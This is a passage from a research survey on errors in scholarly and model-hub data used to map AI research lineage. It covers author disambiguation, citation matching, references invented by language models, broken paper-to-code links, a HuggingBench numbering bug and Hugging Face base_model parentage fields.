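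In biology, people with Asian surnames made up 17% of authors but 62–69% of those misidentified, depending on the method. In computer science, they made up 32% of authors and 83–87% of those misidentified. Combining these shares with the overall error rates gives each group's approximate risk of misidentification.

| Field and method | Asian surnames misidentified | Other surnames misidentified |
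|---|---|---|
| Biology, first initial only | 68% | 9% |
| Biology, all initials | 31% | 3% |
| Computer science, first initial only | 75% | 5% |
| Computer science, all initials | 35% | 3% |

Over 90% of these errors lumped different people together. For example, the all-initials method credited "Li, X. L." with 18 computer science papers. Xuelong Li wrote 13 of them, and the other five were by two people named Xiaoli Li and one named Xiuli Li.

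Errors like these don't cancel out in large totals. As Porter points out, common names cluster by country and region, and perhaps by field, and these are the units compared in national statistics. A map that merges Chinese authors who share a name would show too few researchers in China and make each of them look too productive.

Better software can reduce lumping, but the same names may then be affected by splitting. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* evaluates Author-ity2009, a system that grouped papers by author in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research. Its precision was above 0.99 for every group of names, including Chinese and Korean ones, compared with an overall precision of 0.84 for matching on surname and first initial. Its recall varied more, and it was worse at finding all the papers by authors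 with Chinese, Korean, Japanese and English names than by those with French or Italian names. A separate test on authors who cite their own earlier work also found more splitting among Chinese and Korean names. Software assigned the names to these groups, sometimes wrongly, but changing a tenth of the assignments at random made little difference to the results.

This is probably because Author-ity2009's designers cared most about avoiding lumping. As the scoring example in the previous section showed, a shared co-author may be enough to link two papers under a rare surname but leave doubt under a common one. When there is doubt, a system with a lenient threshold links the papers and sometimes lumps two people together, while one with a strict threshold keeps them apart and sometimes splits one person, so authors with common names are worse off either way.

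Some splitting comes from blocking, as with the surname "do Prado" in the previous section. Reversing the parts of a name has the same effect, so Wei Wang can appear as both "Wang, W." and "Wei, W." The MEDLINE papers of Patricia Miang Lon Ng appear under both "Ng, P." and "Ng, M.", depending on which given name comes first. Databases may also treat part of a double Spanish surname as a given name, or drop an accented letter and turn López into "Lpez".

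Human editors can help. At DBLP, a computer science database that covers many AI papers, software suggests which author profile a new paper belongs to, and editors check the suggestions. Authors who share a name get numbers, such as "Bin Liu 0001" and "Bin Liu 0002". If the co-authors on a profile fall into separate groups, editors consider dividing it. Kim (2018), in *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries*, tested the September 2017 version of DBLP on several sets of labelled names and found precision and recall of around 0.90 or higher overall. Even with this checking, DBLP was poor at distinguishing authors with exactly the same name.

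### ORCID as a remedy and as a benchmark

ORCID numbers avoid most of these problems. If researchers give their number to a publisher and the publisher includes it with the paper, no software has to interpret the name. However, this only works for researchers who have a number. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* compared ORCID profiles from 2018 with about 40 million author names on MEDLINE papers from 1991 to 2009, and matched 3.1 million of the names, or just under 8%. Coverage of recent papers is probably much higher, since ORCID only started in 2012, but it will never be complete because, as Porter notes, some researchers refuse an identifier or keep their record private.

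Evaluators also use ORCID records as ground truth. These records seem fairly accurate on individual papers, although people occasionally claim work that isn't theirs. In the MEDLINE study, 32,131 author names had labels from both ORCID and US National Institutes of Health grant records. The two sources disagreed on 99 names, and a manual check found ORCID right in 90 of those cases.

The larger problem is that people with ORCID records don't represent all authors. Hispanic names made up 14.2% of the ORCID sample but only 6.8% of all MEDLINE names, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean names were under-represented. Recent papers were over-represented, with 12.1% of the sample coming from 2008, compared with 8.4% of all names. The sample also had too few names from the largest blocks, where many people share a surname and initial. A database could therefore do well on an ORCID test while making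 many mistakes on the names that the test mostly leaves out. Porter's ORCID comparison also covers only people with more than five papers, so it excludes most beginners.

Other sources of ground truth can be even less representative. English names made up 54.5% of the names labeled from grant records, but 24.4% of all MEDLINE names. Author-ity2009 scored above 0.99 on both precision and recall on this easier set.

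Another option is to keep only the profiles on which two databases agree. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, does this with OpenAlex and Scopus. It keeps an author only if each identifier in one database matches exactly one in the other. This should remove many errors that occur in only one database. But at Porter's institutions, where OpenAlex splits about a third of researchers across multiple profiles, the rule could exclude most of them. Those excluded are also likely to have common names, so the remaining sample may have fewer errors but be less representative. The rule also won't detect a mistake if both databases combine the same two people into one profile.

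### A profile with 19,030 publications

Studies of AI research depend on these profiles too. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses OpenAlex data on 7.2 million computer science papers and 5.3 million authors. Its researchers chose 100 author names at random and checked by hand whether OpenAlex had combined different people into one profile. A random sample is a sensible way to estimate how many profiles are wrong, but it can easily miss a few enormous merged profiles. Many of the sampled profiles may also have only one paper, so they couldn't mix two people's work.

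Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an enormous author profile in OpenAlex while comparing five areas of AI research for *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They used 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences, with author data from OpenAlex. Its profile for "Xiaohong Chen" listed 19,030 publications, with many different names and institutions. Over a 40-year career, that would be more than one publication a day. The profile's h-index was 254, meaning that 254 of its publications had at least 254 citations each.

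Li and colleagues argue that such errors have little effect on their results because extreme profiles are rare. Of the 111,329 authors in their sample, more than 88% have an h-index of 29 or less, and only 0.01% exceed 200. Few profiles are therefore as implausible as Xiaohong Chen's, but many more could be wrong, because a profile that combines two ordinary researchers would look like it belonged to one fairly successful person.

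The argument is weakest for Li and colleagues' measures of how often authors change topics and collaborators, which use only the 3,000 authors with the most publications in each area. Lumping several people into one profile adds publications to it, so lumped profiles are more likely to be among those 3,000. Such a profile can also appear to change topics or collaborators when one person in it starts publishing more and another less.

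## Links from paper to paper: citations and claims of influence

Software turns the text of a reference into a link in three steps. Extraction finds the reference list in the file, parsing splits each entry into authors, title, year and venue, and matching looks for that paper in a database. Some publishers shorten the process by sending their reference lists to Crossref, the DOI registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. Borrego and Urbano point out that Crossref doesn't clean or correct what publishers send. They cite a 2024 study of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references in Crossref didn't appear in the articles.

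### How references go missing or match the wrong paper

Automated extraction can miss most of a paper's references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) collected references from papers at three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. When a reference list ran over several pages, GROBID, a program for reading research papers, often missed everything after the list's first page. In some cases it found only about 10 of 50 references.

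İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an audit from earlier that year. The original audit extracted references from the PDFs of 50 surveys on language models and concluded that 17.0% could not be traced to any paper. It had found no references in 16 of the surveys. In others, the software had dropped the space after a DOI and looked up the DOI with the start of the next web address attached. For the correction, İlter took the references from the source files that authors upload to arXiv and found 9,281 instead of 5,514. Of the 939 citations originally counted as untraceable, 652 pointed to the correct paper and none was fabricated. Another 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

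Matching usually compares titles. A common measure of similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a match above 0.9, and only 0.4% of references to real papers score 0.9 or lower. For example, 16 conference papers cite "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty" as "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". Turning one title into the other takes 33 changes, and the longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is only 0.58. The wrong title may come from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, whose "cite" button returns it. A threshold low enough to accept this match would also accept many pairs of different papers with similar titles.

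Matching references by identifier avoids comparing titles, but identifiers can also be wrong. Among 9,012 references to scholarly works, İlter found 41 that described a real work but gave a faulty DOI or arXiv number. In 30 of them, the number belonged to a different paper, so software that relied on it would link to the wrong paper.

### Missing references and duplicate papers in OpenAlex

In November 2025, 64% of OpenAlex's records had no references. Some of those works cite nothing, but Borrego and Urbano mention a manual for the statistics program R whose nine references are all missing. They also cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications that appear in OpenAlex and two commercial databases. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, about 19% fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million).

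Much of the difference may come from OpenAlex's rule of discarding references to works it doesn't index. The commercial databases keep these references as minimal entries. This would explain why *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) summarises what appears to be the same comparison as finding OpenAlex's coverage of references equal or slightly better. If researchers count only references to indexed works, the discarded ones aren't counted as missing. The rule can't explain every missing reference, though. Borrego and Urbano found an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex had five, and one of the missing four was a book that OpenAlex does index.

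Duplicate records are a particular problem in AI, where the same paper often appears on arXiv, on OpenReview and in conference proceedings. Suppose a paper has 300 citations on its arXiv record and 100 on its conference record. Neither figure is complete, but adding them may count some citing papers twice, because those papers can also have two versions. If a citing paper's preprint cites one record and its published version cites the other, the map shows two links for a single citation.

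Keeping only the published record makes some dates wrong. If a preprint from June 2024 appears in a journal in 2025, a paper from October 2024 that cites the preprint will seem to cite a later paper. Merging the versions works better, but authors sometimes change a paper's title between versions. İlter's software therefore compares each reference with both the first and the latest title of an arXiv paper.

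OpenAlex has two records for one *Nature* article, with very different citation counts. The main record has 3,729 citations, close to the 3,473 on the journal's website. The second, which gives PubMed as the source, has 66,550. Splitting one article's citations between two records couldn't produce that number, so OpenAlex has probably included citations of other works. Borrego and Urbano don't estimate how common such cases are.

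### References to papers that don't exist

Language models can write a plausible reference without looking anything up. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references matched no real paper. Newer models invent far fewer. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news article by Gubailovsky, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented a reference. But the references that older models invented remain in the papers that cite them.

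Several audits have counted these papers. Sakai and colleagues confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 of 17,842 papers. They checked only references that mention arXiv or the ACL conferences, so the true number is probably higher. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a scan in which the company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit, published as a letter to *The Lancet*, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. That audit's automatic checker had a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

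| Papers | Period | Share with at least one such reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (Sakai and colleagues) | 2024 | 0.28% |
| | 2025 | 2.59% |
| AI and security conferences (Xu and colleagues) | 2020–2024 | 0.89% |
| | 2025 | 1.61% |
| NeurIPS (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*) | 2025 | 1.1% |
| Biomedical papers (Retraction Watch) | 2023 | 0.04% |
| | 2025 | 0.22% |
| | Early 2026 | 0.36% |

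The levels aren't comparable, because Xu and colleagues also count badly garbled references to real papers, such as the one to AugMix. Their figure for 2020–2024 includes years before ChatGPT, so language models can't have caused all of it. But all three audits that cover more than one period show an increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found the same in computing education, where one conference's proceedings contained 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

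Checking by hand matters because software can flag many real papers. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month reviewing them. They found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid. Language models could not replace this review in 2025. When Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models web search and asked them to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing.

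In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of invented references without judging individual ones. They searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 4.9% had no match at the first attempt. Removing non-academic sources and extracting titles again reduced this share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. They treated the unmatched rate before language models came into use as normal error and attributed any later excess to invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science preprints. Extrapolated to the end of the year, the excess implies 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

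İlter's corrected audit found a fabrication rate of a similar order of magnitude, 0.14% (13 of 9,012 references). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. Missing references therefore cause many more errors in a citation map than invented ones do.

An invented reference produces a link only if the database has a record that matches it. OpenAlex discards references to works it hasn't indexed, which should remove most invented references but also loses genuine ones. Google Scholar, as Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, creates a record for a reference even when it can't find the document. Sakai and colleagues found such a record for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper on jailbreaking language models, which at least two real papers cite. Zhao and colleagues report a steep rise since 2024 in references that exist only as records of this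 kind. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference that enough authors copy would count as real.

Publication doesn't remove many of these references either. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Some invented citations do match a real paper. Nine of the 13 that İlter found combine a real work's subject with false authors and an altered title or venue. One gives the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models that revise their own answers, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that matches by number will link this citation to the real Self-Refine. The citing author may have meant that paper, but the link is poor evidence that the author had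 read it.

### Citing a paper and building on it

Even a correctly matched reference doesn't show why one paper cites another. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. It cites one paper for residual connections, a component of the transformer, another for Adam, the algorithm used to train it, and others for rival translation systems that the transformer outperformed. A citation graph records all of these as the same kind of link.

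Software can try to judge whether a paper used or extended a work it cites from the wording around the citation, the section it appears in and the number of times the paper mentions the work. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, labelled about 450 citations this way by hand, and only about 15% marked work that the citing paper had used or extended. The annotators agreed 93.9% of the time, but two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. That would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

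Their classifier had a precision of 65% at a recall of 90%, and Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label for citations grew out of this work. Among 1,000 citations of which 150 are important, a classifier with those scores would find 135 and wrongly mark about 73 others. Errors accumulate along a chain of citations. If they are independent, both links in a chain of two are correct 42% of the time, and all three links in a chain of three are correct 27% of the time. A citation also counts as "important" here if the citing paper uses the cited work, so the transformer paper's citation of the Adam optimizer would qualify.

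Finer categories are harder to assign. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) reports an F1 of 84.0% with three categories (background, method and comparison of results) but 67.9% on an older dataset with six. Only the older dataset has a separate category for extending earlier work, the closest category to descent, and about 4% of its citations fall into it. These scores predate today's language models, which can read the whole paper instead of a sentence or two.

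A language model can also skip the categories and name the earlier method that a paper modifies, along with what changed. Repeating this for many papers produces a genealogy of methods, much as the agents in *OpenDataArena* trace datasets to their sources. Datasets are easier to trace because one either contains examples from another or doesn't, whereas experts may reasonably disagree about which method another came from. One might trace the transformer to the attention mechanism that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added to a recurrent network in 2014. Another might choose the convolutional translation models of 2017, which had already dropped recurrence so that training could run in parallel. An evaluation that accepts only one parent would mark one of these answers wrong. Software can require the model to quote a supporting passage and check that the passage is in the paper, but authors may describe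 their own influences selectively.

Citation paths are good evidence of chronology and topic. If one paper cites another, some version of the cited paper normally existed first, and the two usually share a subject. Papers several links apart are less likely to share one. For instance, a path through the Adam optimizer paper connects work on translation to work on protein structure.

A direct citation is also some evidence that the citing researchers knew of the earlier work, but it doesn't prove that they read it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted citing unread papers that the tools had suggested. Over a longer chain of citations, the researchers who wrote the last paper may never have heard of the first.

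To show that one method derives from another, a map needs evidence about the methods themselves, such as a shared component or a statement by the authors that they modified the earlier design. A missing citation path doesn't show that the methods are independent, because authors may leave out a source they used or OpenAlex may have lost the reference.

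## Links between papers, code repositories and model pages

A paper, its code and its model are usually on three different websites, with no shared identifier. Authors and uploaders leave web addresses in the paper, in the repository's description or on the model page. They write these for human readers, who can usually tell from the surrounding sentence whether an address leads to the authors' own code or to somebody else's, but software that builds a lineage map has to work out which it is.

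### Searching papers and repositories

The simplest way to link a paper to its code is to look for a GitHub address in the abstract. *Paper2Code* (2025) treats such an address as a sign that the authors released their code, and finds one in 19.5% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024. The true share of papers with released code is probably higher, because many authors put the address in a footnote or at the end of the paper.

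Searching the full text finds those addresses too, but it also finds other people's code. Suppose a paper compares a new translation method with an older one and gives the older method's repository in a footnote. If the new method's code was never released, that may be the only GitHub address in the paper, and the software will record it as the paper's own.

*AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) compares 101 papers on AI agents that do research with a list of 139 repositories. It links 64 of the papers to at least one repository, but identifies a paper's own code for only 15. For at least ten of those 15, an author is also listed as a contributor to the repository, which is good evidence that the code is theirs. Six repositories account for 120 of the 212 links, so a map that treated every link as a code release would attribute a few popular projects to many unrelated papers.

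Software can also start from the code. *SciCoQA* (2026) searches GitHub for repositories whose description or homepage field contains the address of a paper. These fields often name the paper that the code implements, but a student's reimplementation would match just as well as the authors' own code.

### Searching model pages

Software that relies on the arXiv tags described in the first section can mistake the paper that introduced a test for the paper that introduced the model. Copied model cards also cause false links. If somebody quantizes a model and reuses the text of its card, the new page gets the same tags, so one paper may seem to have introduced dozens of models.

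Cards also often link to several GitHub repositories, and software can choose between them by comparing names. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, did this for 388,444 models. Their script kept any GitHub link that contained the name of the model's owner or, if no link did, any that contained the model's name. It found a match for 32,149 models, or 8.27%.

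This rule would reject the correct repositories for some famous models. The paper's examples of correct pairs include google-bert/bert-base-uncased with google-research/bert, and meta-llama/Llama-2-70b-hf with facebookresearch/llama, but neither repository's address contains the model owner's name or the full model name. The rule can also accept a wrong link. The research group EleutherAI keeps its Pythia and Llemma models in separate repositories, but a link to the Pythia repository on a Llemma page would pass because EleutherAI owns both the page and the repository.

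One of the researchers checked the links for the 668 matched language models with at least 10,000 downloads and confirmed them all. But in a random sample of 50 matched language models, 11 had repositories without any training code, and all 11 had fewer than 10,000 downloads. One of those repositories contained only PDF files.

Ajibode and colleagues then searched by hand for the repositories of 971 popular models whose cards had no matching link. They looked through the owners' GitHub profiles and the papers cited on the cards. ClinicalBERT's paper, for example, led them to its code in a repository called RL-DITR, which they could not have found by comparing names. They found repositories for 698 models, but 462 of these lacked the training code or other material showing how the model was made. Even a careful manual search will often find a repository that is related to a model but isn't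 its source.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read the sentence around an address, which should help it reject links to baseline code. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) instructs its model to accept addresses in sentences with "We release our code at" and reject those in sentences with "Built upon the codebase of". It also notes that PDF extraction can break an address in two at the end of a line.

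The choices in these instructions affect the map. *The Silent Hyperparameter* accepts links to the anonymous copies of repositories that authors make for peer review. That is reasonable when counting papers with code, but an anonymous copy doesn't show who owns the repository. *Position* (2026) tells its model to assume that each paper has at most one true repository. If a paper's training and evaluation code are in separate repositories, the map will omit one of them.

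*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 extracts references to code from 500 medical papers that two people had also read. The readers found 39 references. GPT-5.2 found 36 of them, returned a different link for one and missed two. It also reported code in four papers where the readers had found none.

Most of these disagreements were the readers' mistakes. The two "missed" links led to a web application and a dataset, and the "wrong" link led to the correct record through a different address. In three of the four extra papers, the readers had overlooked code in the supplementary files. The fourth had a repository of saved models, which may or may not count as code. This is a very good result, but it comes from a field where few papers share code. Machine learning papers probably mention more repositories by other people,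 and those are the main source of false links.

Yu and colleagues use a language-model agent to look for a paper or repository when a Hugging Face card doesn't link to one. They checked 100 links in their graph by hand and confirmed 96, but all 100 were records of a model's score on a dataset, so the check didn't cover the links to papers and code.

### How many papers lead to a model

*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* measures how often the public record connects a paper to its model. Its researchers collected 191,375 Hugging Face model pages in May 2026, along with 2,214 papers on compact or adapted language models. Of these papers, 30.6% linked to code-hosting sites and 10.5% linked to Hugging Face, but the researchers could match only 5.6% (124 papers) to a particular model page.

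Some of the gap comes from links to organisations and to other people's models, and some may come from the sample. The researchers found the model pages by searching for terms such as sizes, file formats and model family names. Their collection covers less than a tenth of the hub, so a paper may link to a page they didn't collect. For the same reason, none of these percentages describes Hugging Face as a whole.

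One expert from the team then checked some of the automatic labels, starting with 300 that gave a model's role, such as adapter or merge. The expert confirmed 256 of them (85.3%).

| Predicted role | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100% |
| Adapter | 100% |
| Quantized or packaged for use | 100% |
| Base model | 71.7% |
| Merged or mixed | 55.0% |

The 85.3% accuracy doesn't apply to the whole collection because the sample contained 60 pages for each role, and some roles are much more common than others. The weak result for merges matters because a mapping tool that gives a merged model the wrong role may search for only one of its parents.

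In the second check, the expert judged whether the evidence in 200 papers showed where a model came from. The evidence clearly supported a single main parent in 56 cases (28%), but was good enough to assign the model to a family in 158 (79%). A paper may mention Llama many times without specifying which Llama model was the starting point, or may mention it only as a competing model. Because the team used the expert's decisions to adjust its rules, these figures aren't an independent test of the final labels.

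MobileLLM-R1-360M, a small reasoning model, has a complete record. Its page cites the paper and names the exact parent model, and its weights, code and training recipe are public. Such cases are rare. Only 136 of the 2,214 papers (6.1%) combined an identifiable model family with a direct link and a released asset beyond code, such as weights or data. This figure uses a lenient definition of a direct link, under which the same GitHub address can count both as released code and as proof of a connection.

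### Links that drift or stop working

A correct link can still lead to the wrong version. Ajibode and colleagues compared the histories of 904 Hugging Face models with those of the 325 GitHub repositories behind them. They grouped the models by repository and found eight patterns of activity. In the most common pattern (39.4% of groups), work on the two sites overlapped little, and one site was often inactive while work continued on the other. On average, activity on Hugging Face lagged activity on GitHub by 15.82 days. The study compared the timing of changes but did not trace individual ones, so some changes may never have reached the other site.

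Ajibode and colleagues give the example of an Indonesian version of BERT, an early language model from Google. In July and August 2020, the Indonesian model's developers changed the base model named in the GitHub code, corrected some model names and added a training script. The Hugging Face page didn't change until late September, and then received only some of the updates. Anyone who uses the current code to identify the base model of older weights could therefore get the wrong answer. Ajibode and colleagues suggest linking each set of weights to a specific saved version of the code, which would prevent this.

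Other links don't work at all. Sounack and colleagues extracted 447 repository links and couldn't open 38 of them, or 8.5%, even though the links pointed to sites their software supported. Typically the repository was private, the address was malformed, or the link led to a user's profile instead of a repository. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) describes a paper that links to a folder that is no longer in the larger repository. Software that checks only whether the repository exists wouldn't detect the missing folder.

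A link from the repository back to the paper would help repair such breaks. Sounack and colleagues counted one in 36.8% of the repositories they could open. The real share may be closer to half that, because when they tested GPT-5.2 on 29 repositories, only half of the links to papers that it reported were there.

Dead links also affect some subjects more than others. In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) followed every link in 430 language-technology papers from 2020 to 2023 whose authors had promised to release something. Code links mostly worked, but links to promised data were often missing or dead, or led to an empty repository. This happened more often for languages with little data, so a map built from working links would under-represent research on them. The researchers tried each link only once, so some of the failed links may have been down temporarily.

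### What became of Papers with Code

For years, Papers with Code collected these links, so many researchers didn't need to search for them. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes it as a community platform, launched in 2018, that linked machine learning papers to code and reported results. Meta later acquired the site and shut it down in July 2025. Coursera's *papers with code* says the site's data are still public. CodeSOTA, which hopes to replace the site, reports in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) that the archive is no longer updated and the old address now leads to Hugging Face's list of trending papers.

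Hugging Face has started to rebuild it. Niels, a member of its open-source team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was using AI agents to read papers and rank models, and was checking the results himself. At that point he had covered only prominent papers.

Newer graphs also contain the old links. Rafay and colleagues took all 197,566 repositories in SemRepo from a graph version of Papers with Code. They connected 148,185 of them to MLSea-KG, another graph that uses data from the site. If both graphs link a repository to the same paper, this is weak evidence that the link is correct, because the same mistake may have been copied into both.

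No one seems to have published a measurement of how accurate Papers with Code's links were. Rafay and colleagues mention checks of consistency and completeness but don't give an error rate for the links. They also connected 11,867 contributors to author profiles and wrongly describe this as about 6% of all the people in SemRepo. The graph has 2.9 million people, so the share is 0.4%. They seem to have divided by the number of repositories instead. Most of the 2.9 million probably only bookmarked or copied a repository, so the low share isn't alarming in itself, but readers who rely on the 6% figure would expect far more links than the graph contains.

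### HuggingBench, where correct facts reached the wrong models

Software that combines files can attach correct links to the wrong items. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, found this in HuggingBench, a 2025 benchmark built from a graph of Hugging Face with 2.6 million nodes. The benchmark's main task is to recommend models, datasets and applications to users. One file lists which of 25,080 items each user liked. Four separate graphs describe the items, for example by showing who published them or which model they derive from.

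The recommendation programs connect these files by number alone, so they treat item 17166 in the list of likes as number 17166 in the graph. But each graph had its own numbering, and the numbers matched the list in only one of the four. In two of the others, no item had the right number, and in the third only four did. Item 17166 in the list is the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. In one graph, its 153 facts are under number 366541, while number 17166 belongs to an unrelated application with one fact. The programs therefore learned the application's fact as if it described SmolLM2, and learned none of the model's own facts.

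Each set of files passed 34 checks, which confirmed, for instance, that the numbering had no gaps, that names were unique and that every number was within the permitted range. Only comparing the names behind the numbers revealed the error, and that comparison takes seconds. Rerunning the original experiments wouldn't have revealed it, since Podstawski closely reproduced the published scores from the faulty files.

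Podstawski renumbered the three graphs and retrained three recommendation methods. The table shows the share of likes withheld for testing that appeared among each user's top ten recommendations, before and after the correction.

| Graph | KGCL | KGRec | KGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours of each item | 14.96% → 15.91% | 8.45% → 14.57% | 11.69% → 14.45% |
| Neighbours up to two links away | 15.03% → 15.81% | 9.37% → 14.79% | 11.98% → 14.46% |
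| Publishers | 15.40% → 16.04% | 9.43% → 12.04% | 11.52% → 14.75% |

The correction raised every score, by between 4% and 73%, and reversed 10 of 27 comparisons between methods or graphs. In the second row, KGIN scores higher than KGRec with the faulty files but lower with the corrected ones, so a researcher using the faulty files to choose between them would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The 73% overstates the damage somewhat, because the original training runs were short and KGRec learned more slowly from the faulty graph. With up to five times as much training, its score on the first graph rose from 11.07% to 14.81%, a gain of 34%. Some of the improvement also came from giving items any plausible facts. When Podstawski gave each item the facts of a random item of the same type with a similar number of facts, KGRec still did better than with the released files, and it did better still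 with the correct facts.

The overall scores did not show how badly the error affected obscure items. With the longer training, KGRec found only 0.4% of the withheld likes for items with one to four likes in the training data, compared with 2.0% after the correction. For the most popular items, the figure rose only from 14.8% to 15.5%.

For recommendations, though, the graphs mattered little. A simple method that used only the likes scored 16.84%, better than any of the graph-based methods even after the correction. Adding the text of the model pages raised this to 18.46%, and also adding links between items raised it to 18.60%.

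The same mistake can happen wherever files use the same numbers for different items. Podstawski compared two releases of a dataset of Amazon book ratings and found that only 32 of 24,915 items had the same number in both. Each release is consistent by itself, but combining a file from one with a file from the other would mismatch nearly every item.

HuggingBench also has a lineage task, in which a program must name the parent of a derived model. The original researchers removed only the base_model field from the text of the model cards. Podstawski wrote a program that just lists the model names in a card in the order they appear. It put the correct parent first in 54.2% of the 2,055 test cases. TransE, the best published method, which predicts parents from the other links in the graph, did so in 44.2% when Podstawski reran it.

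The benchmark's main measure also gives partial credit, such as half a point if the correct parent is the second guess. On that measure, the card reader scored 0.542, just behind TransE's published 0.559. Putting the names from the card first and TransE's other guesses after them raised the score to 0.831. A new method that reads the cards could therefore do well on this benchmark mostly by copying the parent's name, which wouldn't work for a model whose card doesn't name its parent.

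## Parentage that uploaders declare, and predictions that fill the gaps

Most maps of model families rely on the base_model field in the structured text at the top of a model's card. Hugging Face turns this field into a tag that gives the model's relation to its parent and the parent's address. For example, a fine-tuned model's tag starts with "base_model:finetune:".

Uploaders can type the parent model's address themselves, but software often writes it for them. Horwitz and colleagues found that many merged models are made with a few popular libraries, which typically list the parents in the card. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined about 151,000 pairs of parent and derived language models. In at least 38,165 pairs (25%), the derived model had a tag showing that a training library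 had generated its card. A library records what it loaded, so it should be less likely than a person to name the wrong model. But if the developer loaded the weights from a folder, the library may record only the folder's location.

### From fields to family trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the tags of 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's programming interface, then requested each model's card separately. Each tag that names a parent gives one link, and following the links down from a starting model gives its family. When they compared relatives, they used only fine-tuning links, so that no model had two parents.

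Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, instead followed the base_model field from models up to their ancestors. They started with the 148,729 models that had at least one "like", out of 1,922,385 on the site in August 2025. Tracing ancestors added only 3,517 models, because the other ancestors already had likes. They then counted a model as linked to a dataset if its own page or any ancestor's page named one, which was true of 39,942 models. With this method, a wrong parent can also give a model the wrong training data. The researchers could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 different dataset names on the pages to a dataset on the site.

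Ajibode and colleagues used a second source, the configuration file that describes a model's architecture and that software needs to load the weights. This file often has an entry for where the starting weights came from. The researchers read that entry first and used the base_model field if the entry was missing or incomplete. The file for a model called rockchatbot lists microsoft/DialoGPT-small, but the file for PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed lists only a temporary folder, /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. Software that reads only this entry can't identify the parent, though a person can guess from the model's name that it is BLOOMZ-560M.

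### How many models name a parent

Published coverage figures run from under 30% to over 90%, mostly because researchers count different models and accept different evidence.

| Source | Models counted | Evidence accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | Over 1.5 million models of all kinds | A named parent | Under 30% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models | Any text in the configuration entry or base_model field | 93.5% |
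| Ajibode and colleagues | The same 317,133 | A parent that is also in the collection | About 45% |

Ajibode and colleagues started from 1,048,575 models in January 2025. They removed 533,095 that had no task label, then those without a configuration file, and then the few remaining models that didn't process language. This left 30% of the original list, and these models were bound to be better documented than the rest. The starting number is also one less than the maximum number of rows in an Excel worksheet. If the researchers opened a longer list in Excel with a header row, Excel would have cut off the models beyond that limit.

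The 93.5% includes entries such as the temporary folder above, while the 45% excludes them along with some genuine parents. Ajibode and colleagues discarded names such as bert-base-uncased because they had no data for them. That was the original address of Google's BERT, which is now at google-bert/bert-base-uncased. A link that uses the old name is correct, but an exact search for that name fails.

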